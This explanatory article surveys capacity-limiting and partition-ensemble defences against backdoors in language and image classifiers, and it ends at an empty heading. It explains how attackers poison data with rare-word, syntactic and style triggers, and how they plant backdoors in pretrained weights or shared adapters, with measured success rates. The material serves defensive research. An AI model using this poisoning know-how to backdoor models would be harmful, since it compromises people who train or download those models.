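# Limiting model capacity or partitioning ensembles as defences against neural network backdoors

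## What is a backdoor, and what do these defences try to prevent?

A backdoor in a neural network is a learned rule that produces an output chosen by an attacker whenever a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. The network's other behaviour is unchanged. For example, a spam filter with a backdoor would sort ordinary mail correctly but let through any spam that contained a certain odd word. Attackers usually plant the rule by tampering with training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) describes how developers collect examples from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, where an outsider can leave corrupted material for a crawler to pick up.

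Many defences try to detect poisoning by screening the training examples, checking inputs as they arrive, or examining the finished model for signs of tampering. The defences covered here assume that some poisoned examples will get through, and change the training so that the model does not learn the backdoor. One approach is to limit capacity by training so few parameters, or for so short a time, that the model learns its real task but not the trigger. Another is to train a deliberately weak companion model alongside the main one, so that the companion learns the trigger instead. A third is to divide the data among many models that vote, so that a few altered examples can affect only a few of the votes.

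### One poisoned dataset from start to finish

SST-2, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, is a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative". Its training set has 6,920 sentences of about 19 words each. Suppose an attacker wants bad reviews to pass as good ones. The attacker takes some negative sentences, inserts a meaningless rare word such as "cf" at a random place in each, changes their labels to "positive" and republishes the collection. "Positive" is the target label, the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs. The poisoning ratio is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added, so a ratio of 10% here means 692 sentences.

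Someone downloads the collection and trains a classifier on it, starting from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that is tiny by present standards. Ordinary training adjusts the model to reduce its errors on every sentence, including the altered ones. All 692 altered sentences contain "cf" and are labelled positive even though their wording is negative, so learning the rule "cf means positive" lowers the training error. The rule adds few errors on other sentences, because "cf" hardly ever appears in unaltered reviews.

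Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, ran this attack with four such words at a ratio of 10%. Their BERT model had a clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on test inputs without a trigger, of 91.27%, which would give an owner who checked it no cause for alarm. To measure the attack success rate (ASR), a tester adds the trigger to every test input from outside the target class and calculates the share that the model assigns to the target label. The ASR was 94.63%, so the model labelled nearly every negative review positive once it contained the trigger.

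Experiments on text commonly poison ten per cent of the training data, though a real attacker might manage far less. In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022), Cui, Yuan and colleagues recommended testing a range of ratios, since more poison tends to raise the ASR but also makes the tampering easier to notice. They also distinguished attacks that change labels from attacks that add the trigger only to sentences already in the target class. The second kind leaves no wrong labels for an inspector to find, but the model has more difficulty learning to link the trigger to the class.

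Backdoors are one type of data poisoning. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them from indiscriminate poisoning, which aims to make a model worse at everything, and from targeted poisoning, which aims to cause errors on specific, unaltered test inputs. A backdoor attacker has to tamper with the training data, and someone must add the trigger to the input at test time, but the attack then works on almost any input.

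### The triggers that experimenters use

The simplest text trigger is a rare word, such as "cf". A trigger can also be a whole sentence. Wu and colleagues inserted "I watch this 3D movie" at a random point in each review and got an ASR of 99.89% on the same dataset. Both kinds of trigger are conspicuous. A stray "cf" breaks the flow of a sentence, and a simple filter for improbable words can often remove it.

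That weakness led attackers to rewrite the whole sentence. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) used sentence structure as the trigger. A paraphrasing program rewrites each chosen sentence to open with a subordinate clause, so no single word reveals the attack. For example, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". In the paper's tests, the syntactic trigger kept an ASR above 90% against a defence that cut the ASR of inserted triggers to about 50%. Style attacks work similarly, but the program rewrites the sentence in a particular style, most often that of the Bible. On undefended BERT models, Wu and colleagues measured an ASR of 93.53% for the syntactic rewrite and 77.19% for the Bible style.

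Attackers can also put triggers in images. A patch trigger is a small fixed pattern, such as a square in one corner, while a blended trigger is a faint pattern mixed into the whole picture. Zhu, Qin and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, a 2022 paper mainly about text. They distinguish local triggers, such as a word or a patch, from global ones, such as a rewrite or a blend, and suspect that global triggers are easier for a model to learn because they alter more of the input.

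### Why a clean model's ASR is not zero

A backdoor with an ASR of 25% may work much less than a quarter of the time, because ASR also counts the model's ordinary mistakes. A BERT model trained without any poisoned data will still classify some negative reviews containing "cf" as positive. In a task with two classes, every misclassified negative review receives the target label. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, measured this background rate at 4.2% on SST-2.

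The background rate is much higher with rewritten sentences. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, trained BERT models on clean and poisoned versions of SST-2 and tested both on the same triggered sentences. Their results appear below next to similarity scores from Cui and colleagues, who used a separate language model to compare each triggered sentence with its original. A higher score means a closer meaning.

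| Trigger on SST-2 | ASR, clean model | ASR, poisoned model | Difference in points | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted rare word | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 | 92.97 |
| Syntactic rewrite | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 | 66.49 |
| Bible-style rewrite | 79.98% | 94.70% | 14.72 | 59.42 |

Most of the style attack's apparent success has nothing to do with a backdoor, for two reasons that Shen and colleagues give. First, some rewritten sentences are so unlike ordinary reviews that the model misclassifies them. In the poetry style, a detector flagged 21.1% of the test sentences as unlike the training data. Second, some rewrites change the sentence's meaning. If a paraphrase turns a complaint into praise, "positive" is the correct answer, but the tester still counts it as a successful attack. The similarity scores fit this account, since the two rewrites are the least similar to the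 original.

Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference between the poisoned model's ASR and the clean model's. This is a sensible correction, but the clean model's ASR varies with the dataset and the type of model. For the syntactic rewrite, it was 25.46% on film reviews and 6.02% on news topics, both with BERT, and an older type of network reached 47.59% on the film reviews. For the style trigger, Wu and colleagues' poisoned model had a lower ASR (77.19%) than Shen and colleagues' clean one. The two groups' test sentences therefore probably differ, and subtracting one group's baseline from the other's result would be unreliable. As a rough guide, an ASR of 25% after a defence means that some of the backdoor remains if the trigger was an inserted word, but it may mean that the defence removed the backdoor completely if the trigger was a syntactic rewrite.

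### Where the poison enters

In the film-review example, the attacker poisons the training data. The attacker releases a dataset but knows nothing about the model that others will train on it and has no say in how they train. The defender controls everything after the download. Zhu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both designed their defences for this situation. The ideas described above suit it because the rule does not exist until the defender trains the model.

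In weight poisoning, the attacker plants the backdoor in a pretrained model and publishes it, and the defender then trains the model further on data that may be entirely clean. Kurita and colleagues showed that the backdoor can survive this further training. After three passes of clean training in which every weight could change, one of their poisoned BERT models still classified 100% of negative sentences containing the trigger as positive. Its accuracy on clean data was 93.1%, compared with 92.9% for an unpoisoned model. In one of their examples, adding "cf" to a review that mocks a "lifeless movie" raised the confidence in a positive verdict from 0.10% to 100%.

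A defence that restricts training might even help the attacker here, because changing fewer weights leaves more of the attacker's changes in place. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) raises this concern about methods that update only a small part of a model.

A backdoor can also come from an add-on module. People share small trained modules for large models on public sites such as Hugging Face, and Liu, Mo and colleagues (2024) warn in *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* that users download them without knowing whether they contain a backdoor. If users add such a module without training it further, a defence that limits training cannot help them. The module's small size does not protect them either, because the attacker has already trained it to respond to the trigger.

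### Adapters, LoRA and voting

The usual way to fit a pretrained model to a new task is full fine-tuning, which means further training in which all the weights can change. BERT represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of 768 numbers, so even a single matrix that turns one such list into another has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights.

An adapter is a small trainable module added to a pretrained model whose original weights stay frozen. Developers adopted adapters to save memory and computing time, and researchers later noticed that they might also protect against backdoors. Three designs recur in the experiments. The earliest, which many papers call "Adapter", inserts small layers into the network, each of which squeezes the data through a bottleneck and expands it again. Prefix-tuning adds a sequence of trainable vectors, which the network processes as if they were extra words in front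 of the text.

The third is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves each chosen weight matrix W in place and adds a correction:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 768 by 768 and the rank is 8, then A is 8 by 768 and B is 768 by 8. For an input x the layer computes Wx + B(Ax). A first reduces the 768 numbers in x to 8, and B expands those 8 back to 768. Whatever the input, the correction can therefore push the output in at most 8 independent directions, and that number is the rank of the update. Training adjusts only A and B:

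(8 × 768) + (768 × 8) = 12,288

This is about 2% of the 589,824 weights in W. At rank 1, the count falls to 1,536. These counts are for one matrix, and a developer who adds LoRA to every layer trains a separate pair for each chosen matrix.

Such a restriction lowers model capacity, roughly the range of functions that the trainable part can fit under its training settings. The capacity defences assume that 12,288 numbers per matrix are enough for the model to learn to tell praise from complaint, but too few for it to also learn that "cf" means positive. It is not obvious that this should work, because the "cf" rule looks far simpler than anything needed to judge a film review.

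In majority voting, the defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has all the models vote on each new input. The class with the most votes is the answer, and a fixed rule settles ties. If five models vote on a review and three choose "negative", the answer is "negative", even if the other two learned the trigger. The defender therefore doesn't have to assume that a model can't learn the trigger. The set of models is called a partition ensemble, and each model is a base classifier. Since each training sentence goes to only one base classifier, a single poisoned sentence can corrupt at most one vote. This lets the defender calculate a certified radius for a given input, which is the number of poisoned training examples that provably cannot change the ensemble's answer.

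## Does a network need spare capacity to learn a trigger?

Capacity defences assume that a network with just enough capacity for its real task has none left over to learn the trigger. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) makes this idea precise and proves a version of it for a simplified model of learning. The proofs explain what property a model must have to learn a backdoor, but they are much less help in deciding whether a particular network has that property.

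### The attack as a mathematical problem

Manoj and Blum consider tasks with two labels, +1 and −1, and write h* for the true classifier, which gives every input its correct label. The learner chooses from a fixed collection of functions called the hypothesis class, such as all the straight lines that divide a plane in two. The class contains h*. The learner uses empirical risk minimisation, which means it picks a function that makes as few errors as possible on the training set.

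In this framework, a trigger is a patch function that turns an input x into an altered input patch(x). The change can be easy to notice, but it must not affect the correct label, so h*(patch(x)) = h*(x) for every input x that clean data can produce. Inserting "cf" into a film review meets this condition, but some style rewrites do not.

The attacker knows the true classifier and the distribution of the clean data, which is more than most real attackers know. The attacker picks a target label t, a patch function and a number m, then draws m random inputs from the other class, patches them, labels them t and adds them to the training set. Success requires two things:

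- Some function in the class fits all the clean and poisoned examples without error.
- With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's function assigns t to at least a share 1 − ε of patched inputs from the other class, however many clean examples the learner has.

The attack success rate (ASR) is 1 − ε. A learner with plenty of clean examples will also learn a function that is accurate on clean inputs.

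### Counting the extra rules a model can hold

Memorization capacity is the number of extra rules that the class can hold on top of the real task. Formally, it is the largest k for which there are k separate, non-empty sets of inputs X₁, …, Xₖ with the following property. For every choice of labels b₁, …, bₖ, the class contains a function ĥ such that

ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and

Pr[ĥ(x) = h*(x)] = 1 for x drawn from the clean data.

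The class can assign either label to each set and still classify clean data correctly, which is possible only if clean inputs essentially never fall in these sets.

The number of extra points a model can memorise depends on the task as well as the model. In one of Manoj and Blum's examples, the model class contains functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that switch between +1 and −1 at most d times, while the true classifier switches only s times. Relabelling a single isolated point takes two extra switches, one on each side, so the class can memorise at least (d − s)/2 points, rounded down. If the task needs one switch and the class allows five, the class can memorise at least two extra points.

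For a backdoor, the relevant sets are those that a patch can produce, each containing the patched versions of all inputs from the other class. Manoj and Blum proved that if the memorization capacity for such sets is at least 1, some patch gives the attacker a successful attack. The number of poisoned examples it takes is on the order of

(1/ε) × (VC + log(1/δ))

where VC is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. Memorization capacity never exceeds the VC dimension, and a capacity of k lets the attacker plant k backdoors with different triggers at once.

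They also proved the converse, that no attack can succeed if the capacity for these sets is zero. For an attack to succeed, patched inputs must have zero probability in clean data, because otherwise the backdoored function would mislabel them and lose clean accuracy. h* gives patched inputs their correct label and the backdoored function gives them t, while the two functions agree on all other relevant inputs. The class can therefore label the patched inputs either way, so its capacity is at least 1.

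This second theorem rules out only attacks that can bring the ASR as close to 100% as the attacker likes without reducing clean accuracy. An attack with an ASR of 60% and a small loss of clean accuracy might still be possible on a model with zero capacity. Manoj's doctoral thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), restated both theorems with the same assumptions.

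Examples of zero capacity tend to be either useless or highly idealised. A class whose only function always outputs +1 can't learn a trigger or anything else. In a more useful example, the decision boundaries are flat and pass through a fixed point, and clean data fills a convex region such as a disc. Tilting the boundary to include triggered inputs would then misclassify a wedge of clean ones.

### A two-dimensional example

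Suppose the clean data consist of two points, (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1. The trigger adds (0, 1), so the attacker turns (−1, 0) into (−1, 1) and labels it +1. A linear classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts its sign. Suppose also that training requires a margin of 1, meaning that every training example's score must have the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1.

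The clean points require w₁ ≥ 1, and the shortest w that satisfies them is (1, 0). The poisoned point adds the requirement −w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, so w₂ must be at least 2. The shortest solution is now w = (1, 2), whose length is √5, or about 2.24. It gives the clean points scores of 1 and −1, as before, and gives the poisoned point −1 + 2 = 1. Clean data always have 0 in the second coordinate, so w₂ does not affect their scores and is spare capacity that the attacker can use.

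If the clean data filled a disc around the origin instead, it would constrain w₂. The boundaries for weights (1, 0) and (1, 2) lie about 63° apart, so a learner that moved from the first to the second would mislabel about 35% of the disc.

In the example with two clean points, the learner can remove the spare capacity by limiting the length of w to 1. This rules out (1, 2). The only w that still gives both clean points a margin of 1 is (1, 0), which gives the triggered point a score of −1 and so classifies it correctly.

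The length limit blocks the backdoor only because the learner must also meet the margin. Shrinking (1, 2) to a length of 1 gives roughly (0.45, 0.89). This classifier gets both clean points right and still labels the triggered point positive, but with scores of size 0.45 instead of 1. A learner with limited weights can therefore still learn the backdoor if it accepts lower confidence on clean data.

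Manoj and Blum have a theorem for this case. They assume that patches are no longer than γ, the distance from the best boundary to the nearest clean point (1 in the example), and that the learner limits the length of w to 1/γ. Given enough clean and poisoned examples, no w within that limit gives every training example a margin of 1. Such a w would have to score some clean negative input at −1 or below and its patched version at +1 or above, so the patch would have to raise the score by at least 2. A patch no longer than γ can only do that if the length of w is at least 2/γ, twice the limit.

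The theorem proves that the learner must fail on something, but not that it fails on the poisoned examples, so it is better suited to flagging a suspect dataset than to guaranteeing a clean model.

### The number of poisoned examples and their share

Which examples the learner gives up depends on how it trades one error against another. A common choice is the hinge loss, a penalty equal to the amount by which an example's score falls short of the margin. If a share p of the training data is the poisoned point and the rest is clean, the average penalty in the example is

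(1 − p)(1 − w₁) + p(1 + w₁ − w₂) = 1 − (1 − 2p)w₁ − p·w₂

Among all w of length 1 or less, the one that minimises the penalty has direction (1 − 2p, p). It labels the triggered point positive only if p exceeds 1 − 2p, so the attacker must poison more than a third of the training data. At a poisoning ratio of 10%, the learned w is about (0.99, 0.12) and gives the triggered point a score of −0.87, so the backdoor fails.

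Without the length limit, the learner can reach a penalty of zero with w = (1, 2), and it will do so even if the poisoned point is one example in a million. The clean data does not pull w₂ back towards zero, so adding more of it does not help.

In Manoj and Blum's general result, the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs also does not depend on the size of the clean dataset. A learner that can fit all its training data will fit the poisoned examples however rare they are, so the attacker only needs enough of them for the learner to extend the rule to new triggered inputs. If 500 are enough, they make up 10% of a dataset of 5,000 but only 0.05% of a dataset of a million. A tiny poisoned fraction may therefore be enough to backdoor a model trained on a very large dataset, a concern that later experiments on language-model pretraining have examined.

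In the example, an attacker can also get around the limit with a longer trigger. If the trigger adds (0, a) instead of (0, 1), the share of the data the attacker must poison falls from 1/3 to 1/(2 + a²). With a = 3, this threshold is about 9%, so an attacker who poisons 10% of the data succeeds against the same restricted learner.

### Backdoor learning curves

Real classifiers show much the same pattern when they are simple enough. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, gradually increased the influence of the poisoned examples and watched how quickly a classifier learned the trigger. The classifier's weights w minimise

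L(clean data, w) + β·L(poisoned data, w) + λ·Ω(w)

L is the loss, a measure of error, and Ω is a penalty on large weights, such as the sum of their squares. λ sets the strength of this penalty, which is known as regularisation. Poisoned examples have no effect on training at β = 0 and count as much as clean ones at β = 1.

The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test inputs, with the attacker's label counted as correct, against β. A steep drop near β = 0 means the classifier learns the backdoor even when the poison has very little weight in training. If the loss stays high until β is close to 1, the classifier struggles to fit the trigger.

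The steepness at β = 0 gives a single number, the backdoor learning slope:

θ = −(2/π) × arctan(∂L/∂β)

The arctangent keeps the result between −1 and 1. A value near 0 means the classifier is hardly learning the backdoor, and a value near 1 means it is learning it very quickly. The derivative is −∇L · H⁻¹ · g, where ∇L is the gradient of the triggered test loss, g is the gradient of the loss on the poisoned training examples and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole objective. Regularisation with a penalty on squared weights adds 2λ to every diagonal entry of H, so the poisoned examples can move the weights less as λ increases.

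A developer could use the slope to search for settings that resist backdoors, because computing it doesn't require retraining the classifier on poisoned data for every setting. But it does require examples of the trigger, and a developer who had those would have better options. In practice, the developer would have to guess a plausible trigger and hope that the real one behaves similarly.

Cinà and colleagues tested three kinds of linear classifier and a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which can draw curved boundaries. They used three pairs of image classes, each pair with 1,500 training images: the digits 7 and 1 from MNIST, aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, and tench (a fish) and trucks from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, the classifiers worked on features from AlexNet, a pretrained image network. The main triggers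 were a 3 × 3 patch on MNIST, an 8 × 8 patch on CIFAR-10 and a faint pattern across the whole image on Imagenette. The researchers generally poisoned 10% of the training data.

The attack swapped ones and sevens. A linear classifier is too simple to learn that backdoor with a single trigger, so each class needed its own. A fixed pattern always shifts a linear score in the same direction, so it can push sevens towards "1" but cannot also push ones towards "7".

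The experiments covered ten regularisation strengths for the linear classifiers and 50 combinations of settings for the kernel machine. With some of these settings, clean accuracy was high and the backdoor mostly failed. For the kernel machine, this happened when strong regularisation was combined with a kernel setting that kept the decision boundary from bending sharply. One sentence in the paper describes the safe linear classifiers as "low-regularized", but this is probably a mistake, since the curves and the paper's advice to regularise as much as possible both imply that the safe classifiers were strongly regularised.

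A larger or more visible trigger left fewer safe settings, as expected from the two-dimensional example. Also as in that example, linear classifiers generally needed larger weights to learn the backdoor. A poisoned classifier for sevens and ones had high weights in the bottom right corner of the image, where the trigger was. Flexible kernel machines could learn the trigger without larger weights, presumably because they already had enough spare capacity.

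### How far this extends to deep networks

The evidence for deep networks is more limited. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained image networks, ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50, on all ten Imagenette classes. They varied network size and the number of passes through the data instead of λ. The trigger was meant to make the network label each image as the next class in the list, and the table gives the share of triggered images for which it did.

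| Network | Passes through the data | Attack success, 5% poison | Attack success, 15% poison | Clean accuracy, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 10 | 41.63% | 88.04% | 95.88% |
| ResNet18 | 50 | 52.56% | 88.93% | 97.37% |
| ResNet50 | 10 | 71.97% | 94.40% | 97.81% |
| ResNet50 | 50 | 80.67% | 95.09% | 98.81% |

At 5% poison, the smaller network with short training roughly halved the attack's success compared with the larger network and long training, but it also lowered clean accuracy by about three points. That reduction in attack success is worthwhile but far from enough to make the network safe, and most of it disappeared at 15% poison. None of these settings produced a network that learned the task and ignored the trigger.

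The slope was also a poor guide for choosing between settings here. The exact formula is unstable for deep networks, so the researchers estimated the slope by comparing β = 0 with a small positive value. With the smallest step, every network scored above 0.995. ResNet18 after ten passes scored 0.9955 at both poisoning ratios, although the attack succeeded on 41.63% of images at one ratio and 88.04% at the other.

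Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, changed the width of the networks directly. They studied federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a model on their own data and a central server averages the results. The attacker controlled a few of the devices. The backdoors used rare but natural inputs instead of an added trigger. For example, the attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as "truck" and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

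The photograph experiments compared VGG-9, a nine-layer image network, with a version half as wide and a wider one. The tweet experiments used a recurrent network, an older type that reads text word by word, with its two main dimensions set to 25, 50, 100 or 200. The backdoor was easier to insert into the wide image network and harder to insert into the thin one. In the text network, it was easy to insert at dimensions of 100 and above and became harder to insert below that.

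The smaller networks also did worse at their real tasks. Wang and colleagues concluded that limiting capacity might prevent backdoors but would reduce accuracy. They plotted these results without giving figures in the text, so it is hard to judge how much accuracy a defender would lose for a given amount of protection. Their attacks also differ from the poisoning of film reviews, because a federated attacker can take part in many rounds of training and keep reinforcing the backdoor.

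The same paper contains a theorem that links width to spare capacity in deep networks. Suppose the inputs the attacker cares about have adversarial examples, which are slightly changed versions that an untampered network misclassifies. Suppose also that, at some layer of a fully connected network, the internal representations of all the examples are linearly independent. Then the attacker can create the backdoor by changing only that layer's weights. Independence guarantees that some weight change will have the desired effect on the chosen examples and no effect on any clean one, much as w₂ did in the two-dimensional case.

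Linear independence is a demanding condition because the layer needs at least as many units as there are examples. For the 6,920 film-review sentences, a layer of 768 units, the width of BERT's representations, would fall well short. A fine-tuning set of a few hundred examples could meet the condition. But the condition is sufficient for a backdoor, not necessary, so failing to meet it doesn't rule one out.

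### Can a model be large enough for the task but too small for the trigger?

Most capacity defences count trainable parameters, but these results suggest that this is a poor measure of capacity. In the two-dimensional example, the classifier that learned the backdoor and the one that resisted it both had two weights. In Cinà and colleagues' experiments, the strongly regularised linear classifiers had as many weights as the weakly regularised ones. At 5% poison, the attack's success against ResNet18 rose by about 11 points between the tenth and fiftieth epochs, although the network stayed the same size. A LoRA update of a given rank might therefore resist a trigger at one learning rate and learn it at another, so experiments with small adapters have to be judged on the training settings as well as the adapter's size.

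Cutting the number of weights may also leave plenty of capacity to learn a trigger. Halving the width of VGG-9's layers reduces its weights from about 9.2 million to about 2.3 million, which is still about 46 for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which large networks fitted training data with random labels. A network that can memorise thousands of unrelated labels can surely fit one consistent rule.

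A more basic problem is that a trigger may need hardly any capacity. One of the simplest useful text classifiers gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. If "cf" never appears in clean reviews, its weight can take any value without affecting predictions on them. Training on the poisoned reviews will raise that weight until "cf" outweighs the criticism around it. This classifier cannot handle sarcasm or even "not good", but it has a memorization capacity of at least 1. A network that can handle sarcasm will almost certainly have enough capacity to learn "cf" too.

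The theorems do not settle whether a neural network needs spare capacity to learn a trigger. Manoj and Blum worked out memorization capacity for linear classifiers and for functions on an interval, but it is not easy to determine for a network such as BERT. They also note that their results on detecting backdoors do not automatically extend to deep learning, because VC dimension arguments do not explain why neural networks do well on new data. Their estimate of how many poisoned examples an attacker needs relies on the same kind of argument. The proof that spare capacity is enough for an attack assumes that the learner fits its training set as well as it can, which is not true when a defender stops training early or penalises large weights.

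A capacity defence has its best chance in this last gap. A useful network can nearly always represent the trigger rule, so the defender can't count on making the rule impossible to learn. But the defender can make it harder to learn, so that restricted training uses its limited capacity on the many clean examples before the few poisoned ones. The length limit did this in the two-dimensional example, and strong regularisation did it for the simple image classifiers. The attacker can respond by making the trigger easier to learn, with a bigger patch or more poisoned examples, and in these experiments that usually worked.

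## How can a small adapter keep a fine-tuned model from learning the trigger?

Zhu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model first learns the patterns that most training examples share and only later learns the trigger. They therefore propose restricting training so tightly that the model learns only the shared patterns. They tried three restrictions: an adapter whose weights all come from one very small vector, fewer passes through the data, and a lower learning rate. All three can work very well when the trigger is an inserted word, but they are much weaker against other triggers. The best setting also depends on the attack, which the defender does not know.

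### Common patterns first, rare ones later

The idea comes from research on mislabelled data. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT to recognise names in text after randomly changing up to half of the labels. In the first of three phases, performance rose quickly on both the training data and new text. It then levelled off for several passes through the data, during which BERT still predicted the right labels for mislabelled examples. In the last phase, BERT memorised the wrong labels and its performance on new text fell. If training stopped in the middle phase, random errors in 30% of the labels reduced performance on new text by only 0.9%.

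Pretraining seems to cause the middle phase. Two other pretrained models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, also had this phase, but a network with BERT's design and random starting weights did not.

Zhu and colleagues apply this to poisoned data and describe two stages. In the moderate-fitting stage, the model mainly learns the features of the real task. In the overfitting stage, it also learns the trigger.

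But a trigger differs from random label noise because it follows a rule. A network can only memorise randomly changed labels one at a time, whereas if it learns the rule from some of the reviews containing "cf", it can apply it to the rest. Tänzer and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to this case, in which they removed most of the sentences containing a particular type of name. BERT needed about 25 examples to start predicting that type and about 100 to do it well. On a biomedical dataset, it needed almost 50 to start. An attacker who poisons 10% of SST-2 supplies 692 examples, so if a trigger is no harder to learn than a type of name, its rarity alone won't stop the model from learning it.

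Later studies disagree about whether models learn right labels before memorising wrong ones. *NoiseBench* (2024) found that models began memorising simulated wrong labels only after a delay, but started to fit real annotation errors immediately. Real errors are probably more systematic than simulated ones, and a trigger is more systematic still. In arithmetic, *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that models at first gave the right answer even to training problems that came with a wrong one, but *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that models memorised wrong labels faster than right ones. Researchers also disagree about whether models learn poisoned examples before clean ones. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) bases a defence on the assumption that a side branch of the network learns poisoned examples early.

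### Why an ordinary adapter may have too much capacity

An adapter seems a natural way to keep a model in the first stage because it trains so few weights. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that most language tasks have a small intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of adjustable values needed to learn the task. A model could therefore learn to classify film reviews with far less capacity than full fine-tuning provides.

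They argue, though, that ordinary adapters still leave too much. The original adapter design computes

A(x) = x + U(τ(D(x)))

as *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021) writes it. D is the narrowing step, τ a nonlinear function and U the step that expands the result again. The narrow middle restricts what passes through the layer, but training can change D and U in any way that lowers the error. Prefix-tuning also puts no limit on the rank of the changes to its trainable vectors.

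LoRA limits the rank of each matrix's update separately. *LoRA* (2021) adds trainable pairs of thin matrices to every layer of the network. If a developer uses rank 8 on two matrices in each of 12 layers, the adapter has 24 pairs with 12,288 weights each, or 294,912 in total. Each pair can change its layer's output in 8 directions, independently of the other pairs. Some directions could serve the film-review task while others pick up the trigger. Zhu and colleagues call this a local low-rank structure and argue that the defence needs a global one, which restricts all the adapter's weights together.

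### Generating all the weights from one small vector

Their method, global low-rank reparameterization, can be added to any of the three adapter designs. A second, very small network generates the adapter's weights, and training adjusts that network instead of the weights themselves. In the LoRA example, it works as follows.

1. Flatten each weight matrix into a list, row by row. An 8 by 768 matrix becomes a list of 6,144 numbers.
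2. Join the lists end to end into one long vector, V, which has 294,912 entries here.
3. Generate V from a trainable vector E, called the embedding, using

   V = Proj₂(σ(Proj₁(E)))

Proj₁ reduces E to a few numbers, σ is a nonlinear function, and Proj₂ expands the result to the full length of V. V is then cut back into pieces, which are reshaped into matrices and put in their places in the adapter. Training runs the examples through the model and uses the errors to adjust E, Proj₁ and Proj₂, while the pretrained weights stay frozen.

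The bottleneck dimension is the number of values between Proj₁ and Proj₂, and Zhu and colleagues set it as low as 1. Unlike the narrow middle of an ordinary adapter, this bottleneck does not process the text. E is the same for every sentence, so after training the small network always generates the same adapter weights, and the developer can save those weights and discard E and the small network.

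With a bottleneck of 1, Proj₂ computes all 294,912 adapter weights from a single number, but the weights can still take almost any values because training also adjusts Proj₂. If Proj₂ stayed fixed, training could only move the weights along a single line or curve. Leaving out any constant terms, Proj₂ multiplies the single number by a separate trainable weight for each entry of V. If the number is 0.5 and the adapter needs the weights 0.2, −0.5 and 0.9, Proj₂ can hold 0.4, −1.0 and 1.8. It can produce any other list in the same way, as long as the number isn't zero.

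So the bottleneck doesn't reduce the range of functions the adapter can represent. It doesn't reduce the number of trainable values either, since Proj₂ alone has as many as the LoRA weights it generates. If a narrow bottleneck keeps the model from learning the trigger, it must do so by changing how training proceeds.

The formula suggests that a narrow bottleneck can make the adapter's weights change more slowly. Adam, a common training algorithm, changes each trainable value by roughly the learning rate at each step, at least early in training. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 for LoRA and Adapter at every bottleneck width. If each value in the bottleneck is 0.5, a change of 0.0003 in Proj₂ changes an adapter weight by 0.00015 at width 1. At width 256, each adapter weight is a sum of 256 products, whose changes can add up to 0.0384, so the weights would change up to 256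 times as fast.

On this account, narrowing the bottleneck is largely an indirect way of lowering the learning rate. This is an inference from the formula, and the real effect also depends on the starting values and the training algorithm. One test would be to adjust the learning rate for each width so that the adapter's weights change equally fast, then check whether the narrow bottleneck still prevents the model from learning the trigger.

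### Fewer passes and a lower learning rate

The other two methods restrict training more directly and need no adapter. In full fine-tuning, the defender can make fewer passes (epochs) through the training data or lower the learning rate, which scales each weight update. Zhu and colleagues reason that many epochs at a low rate are roughly equivalent to fewer at a high one.

Their results for a trigger sentence allow a rough check, because some pairs of settings have the same product of epochs and learning rate. Two epochs at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and ten at 1 × 10⁻⁶ both gave a clean accuracy of 93.03%, with ASRs of 86.95% and 94.08%. One epoch at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and ten at 5 × 10⁻⁷ matched less closely, with clean accuracies of 90.77% and 91.60% and ASRs of 35.20% and 60.75%. In that range, a small difference in training apparently has a large effect on the backdoor.

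*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) tested both methods on a different kind of model, which had 3 billion parameters and was trained on written instructions for ten classification tasks, with about 500 examples of each. The attacker added 100 poisoned examples to make the model treat any text mentioning "James Bond" as positive. After ten epochs, the attack worked on 92.8% of negative test inputs, which came from tasks the model had not trained on. Stopping after two epochs cut this to 21.4% but lowered accuracy by 4.5%. Reducing the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ cut it to 29.9% but lowered accuracy by 8.0%. Here too the model learned its real tasks well before it learned the backdoor, although the defences reduced accuracy more than they usually did on film reviews.

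### The results for inserted words

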